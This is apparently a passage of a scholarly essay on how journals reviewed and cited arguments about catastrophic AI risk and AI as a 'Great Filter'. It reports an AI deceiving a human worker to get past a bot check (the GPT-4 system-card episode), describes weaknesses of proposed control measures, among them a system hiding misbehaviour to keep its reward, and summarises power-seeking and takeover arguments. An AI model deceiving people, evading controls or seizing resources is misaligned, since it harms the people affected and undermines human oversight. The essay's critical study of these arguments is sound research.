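The best-documented case is a group of papers in *Physica Scripta*, the physics journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. On 17 March 2014 the academy held a meeting organised by Häggström. The announcement, which survives in The Kurzweil Library's *Emerging technologies and the future of humanity* (2014), warned against running "blindfolded at full speed" into dangerous territory, much the same image that Häggström later used in *Here be dragons*. Four of the seven lecturers (Baum, Sandberg, Yampolskiy and the philosopher Karim Jebari) later took part in his Gothenburg programme. Ulf Danielsson of Uppsala was the only working physicist among the seven.

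Häggström introduced the resulting papers in a short editorial with the same title as the meeting, *Emerging technologies and the future of humanity* (Häggström 2014). The Chalmers database lists the editorial as "Other text in scientific journal", so it does not count as refereed research. In January 2015 Häggström wrote on his blog that the journal now had a "virtual issue" on the subject, with three papers and perhaps a fourth to come. The papers had appeared in different issues of the journal.

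Most of the selection probably happened when the authors were invited. Someone who sends a physics journal an unsolicited paper on AI catastrophe has to convince an editor that it belongs there, but these authors had already spoken at the academy's meeting, and the academy's journal wanted a collection. Häggström took the same route after the Gothenburg programme, though more slowly. The programme ended in October 2017, and Häggström (2019) announced the ten papers in *Foresight* in March 2019, in *Our special issue on existential risk to humanity is now published*, after what he called a long editorial process.

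### The survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy

One of the three papers was much older than the meeting. In November, almost certainly of 2012, Sotala, Yampolskiy and Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the institute that became MIRI, posted a draft on LessWrong that surveyed ideas for preventing an AI catastrophe, and gave readers a week to comment. They planned to submit it to a sequel to *Singularity Hypotheses*, a book of essays on superintelligence, and later hid the draft in case it annoyed a publisher. In 2013 the survey came out as a MIRI technical report instead, with 82 pages and more than 250 references, and Muehlhauser was no longer an author. Sotala (2013) said on his website that he had done the vast majority of the work. This was the report that Häggström recommended to AI researchers that July.

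*Physica Scripta* received the manuscript on 15 April 2014, 29 days after the meeting, accepted it on 13 November, and put it online on 19 December as Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*. The seven months before acceptance were long enough for a serious revision, but the manuscript may have spent much of that time waiting to be read. The abstract is almost the same as the MIRI report's. Its main addition is an explanation that a catastrophic risk means serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, which physicists may have needed. The reference list grew to 314 entries.

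The PDF of Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey is labelled "Invited comment", while the journal's web page called it a review article. The acknowledgements mention two anonymous reviewers, so the paper went to referees even though it was invited. Sotala and Yampolskiy also thank Häggström for "organizing the event that led to this paper being formally published", along with 47 other named people and several users of LessWrong. The survey discusses proposals by some of the 47, including Steve Omohundro, Robin Hanson and the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Bill Hibbard. They could judge better than almost any referee whether it described their ideas correctly. But most of them already thought the subject important, so they were unlikely to ask whether the danger was real.

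Sotala and Yampolskiy give two arguments for the danger. In the first, AI does more and more of the work and makes more and more of the decisions, until people can't replace it even if it stops obeying them. This anticipates the account of gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues published a decade later. In the second, AI suddenly becomes far more capable or far more numerous, because of a conceptual breakthrough, faster hardware or software that improves itself. The rest of the survey sorts the proposed remedies into things society could do, external constraints on the machine, and ways of designing it to be safe. It comments on each group, and few proposals come out well:

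| Proposal | How it should work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Confinement | People keep the system cut off from the world | Owners will feel economic pressure to release it |
| High discount rate | The system cares mostly about the near future, so it makes no long plans | It can reach a distant goal through a series of near ones |
| Easily satisfied goals | The system gets almost its full reward for behaving well, so it has little to gain from a fight | It may hide misbehaviour to keep the reward |
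| "AGI Nanny" | A limited AI stops anyone building a more dangerous one, then hands over control | Its own goals need precise specification |
| Formal verification | The system proves that a change to itself would preserve its goals before making it | A proof is only as good as its assumptions |
| Value learning | The system works out what people value | Nobody may be able to define the task properly |

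The last difficulty with proofs is that a correct proof can rest on false assumptions. In cryptography, attackers have broken protocols that mathematicians had proved secure, because the proofs assumed things about the software that weren't true in practice. Sotala and Yampolskiy still think verification is worth attempting because they see no other way to be highly confident that a system is safe. For the medium term they favour regulation, confinement, enhancing human abilities, systems that only answer questions, and built-in weaknesses such as easily satisfied goals. In the long run they put most hope in value learning, with human-like designs as an alternative.

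A referee can approve a survey like this without believing that AI is dangerous, since the survey's main job is to report what people have proposed. But the section on the danger also makes claims of its own. It begins with the modest claim that extra resources are useful for nearly any set of goals. The next sentence claims that machines that follow rational economic theory will tend to break into other computers and acquire resources "without regard for anyone elseʼs safety". Thorstad later criticised this step from power being useful to a machine seizing it whatever the harm to others. Either the referees didn't object to it or their objection didn't get it fixed.

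Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also came out in 2014, after Sotala and Yampolskiy had written the survey. In a footnote, they call the book important and say that time constraints in the publication process kept them from taking it properly into account. This is surprising because seven months passed between the survey's submission and acceptance, and a demanding editor might have insisted on an update.

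### What the correction changed

In May 2015 the journal printed a one-page correction, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), *Corrigendum*. It replaces 33 entries in the reference list, all by Goertzel, Hanson, Hibbard and Yudkowsky, without adding or removing any works. The entries had been in the wrong order, so 29 of the 33 had the wrong number.

While this lasted, it could send readers to the wrong sources. Anyone who looked up Yudkowsky's line about the AI that can use your atoms for something else would have found a LessWrong post called "Value is fragile" instead of his 2008 chapter. The citation for Goertzel's GOLEM, a design for a machine that changes itself only in ways that serve its original goals, led to an older essay of his about "positive transcension".

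Most likely, a person or a program re-sorted each author's works after the citation numbers were already in the text. Phrases such as "Brynjolfsson [60] argue" support this explanation, because the plural verb belongs with two authors and one name is missing, as might happen in an automatic conversion. If this explanation is right, the mistake could easily have happened after the referees had finished, so it is not evidence of how carefully they read. The correction did not change any of the arguments.

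The corrected list also shows how much informal work the survey cited. Seven of the eight entries by Yudkowsky give the address of a website belonging to him, MIRI or LessWrong. Once *Physica Scripta* had published the survey, other researchers could cite a physics journal for ideas that had mostly circulated online, although the referees had approved only a summary of those ideas and not the ideas themselves.

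### Baum's companion paper

Seth Baum turned his Stockholm talk into a paper, *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum 2014). It opens with an offer of a million dollars to play Russian roulette. Most people would refuse, but someone who was poor and ill might reasonably accept. Baum uses the term "great downside dilemma" for the choice humanity faces when a technology could either greatly improve life or end civilisation.

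Baum's two precedents are the first nuclear test and the message that astronomers sent from the Arecibo telescope in 1974 to a star cluster 25,000 light-years away. The first dilemma is over, but the second remains because nobody yet knows whether it's safe to attract the attention of extraterrestrials. Baum discloses that a company sending such messages had paid him to help analyse the risk.

Planes or balloons could cool the planet by putting particles into the stratosphere, but the particles fall out within about five to ten years. If a war or pandemic stopped the flights, temperatures would rise quickly while people were trying to recover from the disaster. Baum suggests it might be better to put up with ordinary global warming.

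Baum's other case is AGI. In one scenario, AGI has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 50 per cent chance of letting the population double with no loss in quality of life, so the expected population is the same with or without it. In another, AGI has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, but without it humanity has a 60 per cent chance of dying out from something else. Baum asks whether people should launch AGI in these cases and leaves the answer open. He usefully concludes that people would be less tempted to take the risk if the world were less desperate, so reducing poverty or greenhouse gas emissions might also reduce the risk from AI.

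The two percentages in the second example are not enough, because if the other dangers would take centuries to kill everyone, people could wait and make the AI safer first. Jones's economic model has a similar gap.

Baum thanks two anonymous reviewers and Häggström, who had organised the meeting, for comments, and Suzanne Lidström for detailed editorial comments and "valuable guidance on the design of this paper". Most of the section on AGI is conditional. Baum describes "one line of thinking" and asks what would follow if it had at least some chance of being correct, so a referee could check the reasoning without deciding whether the premise is true. But he also says that geoengineering and AGI carry "much higher probabilities of catastrophe" than the nuclear test or the messages, and he gives no probability for AGI. A referee concentrating on AI would probably have asked for one.

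### Two versions of one paper

Sotala published again in *Physica Scripta* in 2017, and this time two versions of the manuscript are public. In the earlier one, Sotala (2016), *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, he asks how much better than people AI could become and how quickly. According to a note on it, this version doesn't include the changes he made during review. The later manuscript has a submission number ending in R1, which usually marks a first revision.

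The 2016 abstract ends with the claim that AI systems could plausibly become major or even dominant actors within "mere days or weeks". In the revised abstract, Sotala says only that AI could probably still improve substantially on human intelligence. He still suggests a fast rise in the introduction, but his wording there, that AI might develop significant abilities "in a relatively brief time", is vague enough to be hard to dispute.

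He also added a section defining intelligence as the ability to learn, from few observations, which actions will best achieve a goal, and rewrote a passage on weather forecasting. He had originally written that the number of data points always limits long-range forecasts. He improved this in the revision by explaining that data errors, model errors and limited computing time all matter.

Some of these changes may have been Sotala's own idea. But the forecasting correction looks like something a physicist would ask for, and the removal of "days or weeks" looks like the work of a referee who wanted the abstract to claim no more than the paper could support. If so, this is the best evidence in any of these cases that review weakened a claim about AI itself. The referee would have done it by questioning how much the evidence showed, which takes no special knowledge of AI.

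### Garrett's paper

Garrett's paper also started at a meeting, the 2023 International Astronautical Congress, and the preprint still has the congress paper number, IAC-23-A4.2.3, at the foot of each page. Garrett thanks "the referee" for very useful comments on the original submission, which suggests that *Acta Astronautica* used only one, though it may have consulted others.

The preprint's reference list uses the numbers 18, 19 and 20 twice, first for Bennett's paper on compression and the Fermi paradox, an article on AI and astrobiology, and one on simulated civilisations, and then for a standard AI textbook and two general works on AI. When Garrett writes that others have proposed AI as a Great Filter, he cites number 18 and must mean Bennett. In the next sentence he defines AI and cites number 18 again, presumably meaning the textbook.

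Garrett looked at most of his online sources on 1 December 2023 but at Bennett's paper on 19 February 2024, so he probably added the first set of references late and forgot to renumber the rest. The referee may have asked him to cite earlier work connecting AI with the lack of alien signals. This is a guess, but the request would be normal, and a SETI specialist could make it.

There is less sign that anyone pressed him on AI. His argument depends on dangerous AI arriving before a second planet is settled. He cites a source for the claim that settlement may take many decades, but supports the claim that AI could surpass people within a few decades only with the phrase "according to some predictions". He also concedes that machines could spread through the Galaxy, but doesn't answer the expansion objection, which had been on LessWrong since 2012. An astronomer could have raised that objection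 without knowing any computer science, so the lack of an AI specialist isn't a full excuse.

### The reports that anyone can read

*Earth System Dynamics* published the referees' reports on the review by Jehn and colleagues. In the first, from January 2025, the referee mostly answered "yes" to the journal's standard questions. The referee thought the methods solid, but noted that another team would be unlikely to get exactly the same results because the researchers had used their own judgement to label and interpret the clusters. The referee mainly asked for more on what the field loses through its narrow range of authors and topics, and on how other small fields had grown into established disciplines.

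The second referee, in March, also thought the paper clearly deserved publication but had much more to say. This referee wanted a history going back to the atomic scientists and Bertrand Russell, an account of the most influential works instead of the most prolific authors, and examples of governments and the United Nations taking up the field's ideas. Jehn replied to both reports on 21 March, six days after the second arrived. The journal keeps the preprint online and links it to the final article, so readers can compare the two.

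The most interesting disagreement was over why the field focuses on AI. The manuscript had attributed this to the field's origins. The second referee called that potentially misleading, because Bostrom's 2002 article had only one paragraph on AI and the 2008 anthology only one chapter. The referee thought researchers came to focus on AI later, after studying the risks more closely.

That is a fair point about the texts, but it doesn't settle the question. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey cites Bostrom's 1998 article "How long before superintelligence?", so he was writing about the subject before he introduced the term "existential risk". Somebody can care about AI for years and still give it one paragraph in a general article. The argument was about when people became worried, and neither referee had reason to ask whether they were right to worry, since the review only counts and sorts publications.

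Neither referee mentioned that the method drops papers that share too few references with the rest, although this hides much of the field's spread into other disciplines. The second referee sounds like someone from the field, since they remembered once thinking of doing the same study and recommended a paper on emergency foods that Denkenberger had co-written. An editor who looks for a referee with the right knowledge often ends up with a colleague of the authors, who knows the literature well but shares many of their assumptions.

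### Where critics could answer

Published replies can catch errors that referees missed. *Nature* printed one criticism of Gott's rule within about a year. The paper on sleeping civilisations also passed review with an error in its thermodynamics, which Bennett, Hanson and Riedel corrected in a published comment two years later. Both mistakes were in probability or physics, the critics' own areas of expertise.

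Some journals have a procedure for disagreements between referees and authors. Papers in Physics prints a commentary by the referees if they still have major disagreements with the authors after exchanging views. This informs readers of the dispute and lets a referee object publicly without blocking the paper.

The Stockholm papers had a critic nearby, but the exchange took place on a blog. In October 2013 the mathematician David Sumpter wrote a guest post for Häggström arguing that the "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly design ever better machines, was nonsense. Häggström (2013) replied the next day in *No nonsense*. He called Sumpter's argument clear but wrong, and added that he wasn't trying to show that such an explosion was likely. Häggström deserves credit for giving a critic the space, and the blog was much faster than any journal. But someone who finds the *Physica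 Scripta* papers in a library database has no reason to look for the blog, and Sumpter was not among the seven lecturers at the academy five months later.

### Did the referees judge the claims about AI?

Nobody outside the journals can say for certain how most of these papers were reviewed. Referees and editors seem to have asked for definitions, earlier literature, history and more careful wording, and to have accepted claims about what AI will do without much objection. Sotala's missing phrase "days or weeks" may be the exception.

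One reason could be that the referees came from the wrong field. But Sotala reviews research that suggests a deeper problem, which is that experience doesn't produce good judgment in every field. The psychologist James Shanteau classed astronomers, physicists and mathematicians among the professions where experienced people perform well, and intelligence analysts, stockbrokers and clinical psychologists among those where they perform poorly. He attributed the difference largely to feedback. A weather forecaster faces the same task every day and soon learns whether the forecast was right, while an intelligence analyst may never find out. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who came from rival schools of thought about expert intuition, agreed that people can trust it only where events follow stable patterns and the expert has had the chance to learn them. They counted long-range political forecasting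 among the subjects where intuition is practically worthless.

Some people do forecast well over shorter periods. In a tournament that Sotala describes, the best forecasters were more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. Garrett's forecast covers the first two centuries of every technical civilisation in the Galaxy. No astronomer or AI researcher has had feedback on a forecast like that. A computer scientist refereeing his paper would have helped with the details of how AI works, but couldn't have said whether the prediction was right.

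Without knowing the future, a referee can still check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, whether the paper answers the best-known objections, and whether it sounds more certain than it should. These checks require someone who knows the arguments and doesn't already accept them. Such people were hard to find in academic journals in 2014, when most criticism of the case for AI catastrophe was on blogs, but *Physica Scripta* could have asked Sumpter to referee.

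## How faithfully did papers in other fields report the arguments?

Referees seldom have time to look up every reference in a manuscript, so a claim can get stronger as it passes from one paper to the next without anyone noticing. The neurologist Steven Greenberg showed how this happens in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (*BMJ*, 2009). He traced the belief that a protein called beta amyloid damages the muscles of people with a particular muscle disease through 242 papers and 675 citations. Authors mostly cited the studies that supported the belief and neglected the ones that weakened it. Papers with no new data repeated it, which made it look better supported than it was. Some authors cited a hypothesis as if it were an established fact.

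The economic historians Peter Howlett and Mary Morgan edited *How Well Do Facts Travel?* (2011), a book of case studies that focuses more on how facts spread successfully. In it, a fact travels well if it keeps its content and people in the new place find a use for it. This is more likely when the fact comes with support, such as the data behind it or somebody who can explain it.

A paper that reports an argument about AI should include the reasons for it. Nobody has measured what a superintelligence would want, so a reader who is told only that it would be dangerous has to rely on the reputation of whoever said so.

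### Where did Garrett get his claims about AI?

In his 2024 paper on AI as the Great Filter, Garrett lists 62 references. His main claims about the danger, and the support he gives them, are these:

| Claim about AI | Source | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| It could end humankind | Stephen Hawking's BBC interview, 2014 | It could redesign itself ever faster |
| Its arrival will be the biggest event in human history | Stuart Russell's BBC lecture, 2021 | None |
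| Nothing in history has prepared us for it | The historian Yuval Harari's interview with Vox, 2017 | None |
| Competing groups will turn it into a weapon | A journal article, 2023 | They want to outdo one another |
| It could set off a nuclear war | An article in *The Atlantic*, 2023 | Machines decide too quickly |
| A superintelligence is unlikely to share its makers' interests | Ray Kurzweil's book, 2005, but only for the word "singularity" | None |
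| It may see its makers as a nuisance | None | They use up energy and space |
| It could kill them quickly | A preprint on catastrophic AI risks, 2023 | It could release a virus |

Garrett gives reasons for the premises about competition and war. He explains that states want an advantage over their rivals, which could lead them to put early use ahead of safety. But he states the premise about bad goals without giving any reasons for it. Kurzweil is also a strange source to cite there, because he looks forward to people merging with their machines, a possibility that Garrett dismisses in the next paragraph without mentioning him.

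Garrett does suggest a motive, supposing that a machine "focused on computational efficiency" would object to sharing energy and space. This is close to Bostrom's argument about resources, but Bostrom tried to show that almost any goal would give a machine a reason to acquire them, while Garrett picks a goal that would. Garrett cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as one of three sources for a sentence about job losses, biased algorithms and data privacy.

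Garrett could have found the missing reasons in sources he cites. The 2023 preprint, by Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues, has a section on how AI systems might drift from their intended goals and seek power. It discusses engineered viruses mainly as something terrorists might make with AI's help. Garrett also cites Mark Bailey, who had set out Bostrom's reasoning a year earlier.

Interviews and lectures are good evidence that eminent people are worried, and Garrett often uses them only to show that. But he also cites Russell, Hawking and Harari together for the claim that *all* technical civilisations will probably misjudge the effects of AI, and none of the three has any evidence about other civilisations. Russell's phrase about the biggest event in human history was already in the newspaper article he signed with Hawking in 2014, and the doctors in *BMJ Global Health* used it too. These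 three appearances do not represent three separate authorities, because at least two of them come from Russell.

### Bailey's sources

Bailey (2023), who wrote *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, came to the subject from AI. He is a data scientist who had worked on it for the US Department of Defense. He names Bostrom's orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses, cites the 2012 paper that named them, and explains what each implies. He also takes from Richard Ngo's online essay *AGI Safety from First Principles* a distinction between the objectives designers give a system and the goals it actually comes to have. The agent that walked to the coin's old place is an example of this difference.

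So Bailey gave his readers the reasons, but he stated some of them more strongly than in the original arguments. In his version of the orthogonality thesis, intelligence and goals are "completely independent", which he thinks refutes the idea that intelligent agents will come to want similar things. Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible, so unlike Bailey's, it would still be true if nearly all intelligent machines turned out to be kind. Bailey first says that instrumental goals "may be common" among intelligent agents, but a page later he says that any such agent "would likely" develop goals that bring it into competition with others. Thorstad objected to much the same step in Bostrom's argument.

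Bailey also writes that there is "strong evidence" that reducing existential risk should be a global priority. He cites Bostrom's 2013 article *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which makes a philosophical argument. The argument may be a good one, but calling it evidence overstates what the article provides. Greenberg found the same kind of overstatement in the muscle literature.

Bailey's most vivid example is that GPT-4, during safety testing, claimed to have poor eyesight to get a human worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. He presents this as a sign that AI is developing malign goals of its own. He cites OpenAI's system card, the safety document released with the model, which also reported that in preliminary tests GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources without help. Bailey omits this finding, which his readers in the intelligence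 services would have wanted to know.

He makes plainer mistakes when he gets to astronomy and probability:

- He puts Fermi's question during the Second World War, although the account he cites dates it to 1950.
- He credits *Nature* with a study of extinction rates that his own endnote places in *Scientific Reports*, a much less selective journal from the same publisher.
- He uses that study to argue that the Great Filter is probably man-made, but it estimates how often natural disasters would kill off humans, which has no bearing on how hard it is for life to start.
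- In his version of the doomsday argument, the long future contains 10^18 people, but he divides by 10^14. He gets a one in a thousand chance of that future, where his own figures imply one in ten million.

The last mistake weakens his own case, so it was presumably an accident.

### Trespassing

Both men were doing what the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls "epistemic trespassing". His 2019 paper of that name in *Mind* describes experts who pass judgement on questions in a field where they lack the evidence or the skills. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, a great chemist who made claims about vitamin C that medical researchers rejected. Success in one field can make experts confident in another, where they know too little to see what they are missing.

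The errors mostly fall outside each writer's own field. Garrett is careful about what radio telescopes can detect but casual about what machines would want. Bailey reports the AI arguments more fully than Garrett does but makes more mistakes about the Fermi paradox and the doomsday argument. The misreading of the GPT-4 document is the exception, since a data scientist was well placed to read it properly.

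But Ballantyne also recognises that many questions belong to several fields at once. Whether AI explains why we see no sign of other civilisations is one of them, and nobody is an expert in every field it involves. Outsiders can also bring tests that insiders lack. Charles Bennett, for example, used his knowledge of the physics of computing to help expose the mistake in the paper on sleeping civilisations. Ellery, a space engineer, objects that language models are an unlikely route to superintelligence because they have no senses or limbs through which to interact with the physical world. This objection now looks weak for intellectual work, since such models correct physicists' calculations. It is still reasonable for physical work such as mining an asteroid, and any machine would have to do work of that kind to outlive its makers.

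Ballantyne's warning is therefore a stronger objection to working alone than to working outside one's field. Garrett wrote his paper alone, and the only person he thanks is the referee.

### Did "could be" become "is"?

Astronomers knew the idea before Garrett or Bailey published it. A month before Bailey's preprint appeared, six astronomers in Hawaii posted a spoof, *Moonfall* (Brinkman, Gootkin and colleagues, 2023). They note that nobody has confirmed a moon around any of the 5,312 known planets of other stars or found life beyond Earth. They explain both by proposing that advanced AI makes moons fall on their planets, as in a 2022 disaster film.

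In the middle of this, they write that AI "has been suggested as a 'Great Filter'", with no citation, evidently expecting readers to recognise the idea. Eleven years earlier, commenters on LessWrong had looked for anyone who believed it and struggled to find a single person. The joke shows only that the idea had spread, since people can laugh at something without accepting it.

When Garrett's paper came out, other writers mostly kept his hedges, and none of those cited here changed his "could be" to "is". Garrett's title was a question, and in his article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, he asked "what if". By October 2024 the next astronautical congress had a three-page paper called *Reexamining AI as a "Great Filter" for Advanced Civilizations* (2024). Ivliev writes that AI "may act" as a filter, and Ellery that it "has been suggested" as one.

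Each of these sentences is accurate, but a reader who finds the idea in five papers may assume that five people have examined it, when most of them only mention it. Ellery's footnotes make the idea's source harder to trace. He cites Garrett for the rise of superintelligence before people settle other planets, but he cites Hanson's 1998 essay for the suggestion that this is a Great Filter, probably just to credit the term.

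Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) give the fullest discussion in *The Great Filter – Is it just a matter of time?*, a report on a session at an International Astronomical Union symposium. They summarise Garrett's timing argument and his use of the Drake equation correctly. They agree that the threat to humanity is possible, but call the implications for SETI "less clear-cut". They point out that nuclear war or a pandemic could also shorten a civilisation's life. They also ask whether a superintelligence that destroyed its makers would be a danger to itself, since otherwise something would survive to be detected.

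Even so, they slightly overstated two claims. Garrett wrote that his result was "not inconsistent" with the failure to find signals, but they summarized it as "resolving" the Fermi paradox. They also wrote that Toby Ord gave a one in six chance that humanity "will be destroyed" within a century. Ord's figure was for existential catastrophe, which need not kill everyone.

Wilman and colleagues are less careful about computing. They repeat a World Economic Forum article's claim that the computing power AI uses is doubling every 100 days, "leading to" growth of 26 to 36 per cent a year in the energy it needs. Doubling every 100 days means a more than twelvefold rise in a year, so both figures can hold only if the energy needed for each calculation falls by about 90 per cent every year. They don't address this discrepancy, which a computer engineer would probably have questioned.

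Other changes affected what the danger is, or what to do about it. *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology* (Bertolami, 2025) names mass unemployment caused by AI and robots, rather than AI killing people, as one of the threats that people have called the Great Filter. It cites a 2023 article by Jonathan Jiang and colleagues, not Garrett. Unemployment could do terrible harm, but it is hard to see how it would silence every civilisation in the Galaxy without a further explanation, such as Kulveit and colleagues' attempt to explain how it might lead to something worse.

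Ellery cites Garrett for the urgency of developing space technology. Garrett did say that, but he put at least as much weight on regulating AI, which Ellery doesn't mention in that passage. Ellery works on self-replicating machinery for use in space, so he took the half of the advice that he could use. Howlett and Morgan would count his use of the advice as a success but the omission as a loss.

### Garrett changes his explanation

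The biggest change came from Garrett himself. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, argues that advanced civilisations may be common and long-lived, but that AI speeds up their technology so much that they soon stop producing anything we can detect. He supposes that a technology improves a millionfold between the moment when we could first notice it and the moment when it becomes unrecognisable to us. If technology grows exponentially at a rate α, the time in between is

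τ = (1/α) × ln(1,000,000)

A millionfold improvement is about 20 doublings, so the window lasts about 20 doubling times. A civilisation is visible for 500 years if its technology doubles every 25 years, 100 years if it doubles every 5 years, and 20 years if it doubles every year.

He then puts this window into the Drake equation in place of L. As in 2024, the other factors multiply to 0.01, he tries values from 100 to 200 years, and he gets one or two detectable civilisations. But the civilisation that collapsed at the end of those years in the 2024 paper now carries on afterwards, and Garrett writes that the silence need not point to "rarity or self-destruction". He cites his earlier paper only as one of three works on the possibility of losing control of AI, and he doesn't say that he has replaced its conclusion. Another of the three is *Superintelligence*, which he now cites for the right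 subject, although the reference repeats the misspelling "Bostom" from the year before.

A scientist can propose both ideas, since some civilisations could die while others flourish out of sight. But the same number fits both ideas equally well, so it can't be evidence for one over the other. This confirms that we can learn little about AI from the silence.

In 2025 Garrett took the slower two doubling times from Buckminster Fuller, the designer and futurist, who estimated in a 1981 book that human *knowledge* had doubled every century until about 1900 and every 25 years by 1950. Garrett used these as doubling times for *technology*. *SETI's blind spot* (Garrett 2026) gives the same figures as "historical trends" and cites only another paper by Garrett, presumably the published version of the one from 2025. Fuller is not in the references, so a reader would have to go back two steps to learn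 that the trend began as a futurist's rough estimate of how fast knowledge had grown.

The references no longer include the 2024 paper either. Garrett now says the silence may reflect "not a scarcity of advanced civilisations" but how briefly we could detect them. Other people still cite him for the filter.

### Did anything travel back to AI research?

The papers above that cite Garrett are all about extraterrestrial life. Their authors work in astronomy or space engineering, except for Ivliev, who trained in economics. An AI researcher would find little to use in Garrett's paper, because his claims about AI came from AI researchers and commentators. When an AI researcher does cite another field for a claim that began in AI research, it can look like independent support, as happened when Yampolskiy quoted Hippke and Learned on the impossibility of containing an alien message.

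The complex-systems work has fared better, because some of the people who wrote it also advise governments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists 93 contributors, including Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who proposed the accumulative catastrophe, and Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The list also includes Thomas Dietterich and Arvind Narayanan, who have both criticised alarm about AI, but not Garrett or Bailey.

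### How reliable was the field they were reporting?

Even a faithful report can repeat a bad argument, and some critics of existential risk research think the original arguments are flawed. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp first circulated *Democratising Risk* in December 2021. They traced the "techno-utopian approach" that they saw as dominant to three commitments: transhumanism, the view that more happy lives make a better world, and a strong form of longtermism. In their view, these commitments affect how the field defines its terms. On Bostrom's definition, for example, a comfortable society that permanently gave up on advanced technology could count as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study the risk of extinction separately from the question of which futures are worth having.

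Wilman and colleagues reported "existential catastrophe" as the destruction of humanity. Many readers would do the same, because that is what the phrase sounds like. Some of the blame belongs to the researchers who chose a frightening term and defined it unusually broadly.

Cremer wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that some readers had told the pair the field was already diverse and no single approach dominated it. She added that some of the same people then tried to stop publication because they feared offending funders. If so, that counts against their claim of diversity. But the claim has some support, since Jehn and colleagues later found ten clusters of research, with AI making up only about a quarter of the publications.

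A better reply to Cremer and Kemp is that the case for taking AI risk seriously doesn't need the techno-utopian premises. Jones justified heavy spending while counting only people alive today, and Shulman and Thornley recommend arguing that way in politics. Cremer and Kemp's criticism is much stronger against the claim that extinction matters more than everything else put together.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues focus more on how the field's members form their beliefs than on the field's values. They argue that forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions reinforce one another, and that the community's moral convictions have merged with its claims to knowledge. Those claims gain influence as members take jobs in companies, universities and government.

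In his endnotes, Bailey cites journal articles alongside Ngo's online essay, an open letter and a forecasting website whose users expected artificial general intelligence around 2032. Ngo's essay is careful work and the forecast is an average of guesses, but an outsider couldn't tell that from the endnotes.

The obvious reply to Ahmed and colleagues is that people usually join a field because they think its subject matters. Doctors who campaign against nuclear weapons also share moral convictions, and it doesn't follow that they are wrong about radiation. Anyone can also object to a forum post within hours. On whether AI explains why we see no sign of aliens, the forum discussion was better than the journal article, because Lewis and his commenters had worked through the expansion objection, which Garrett didn't answer. But most people in that discussion assumed that a superintelligence would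 have dangerous goals, so they didn't test that premise, which Garrett later repeated without giving a reason.
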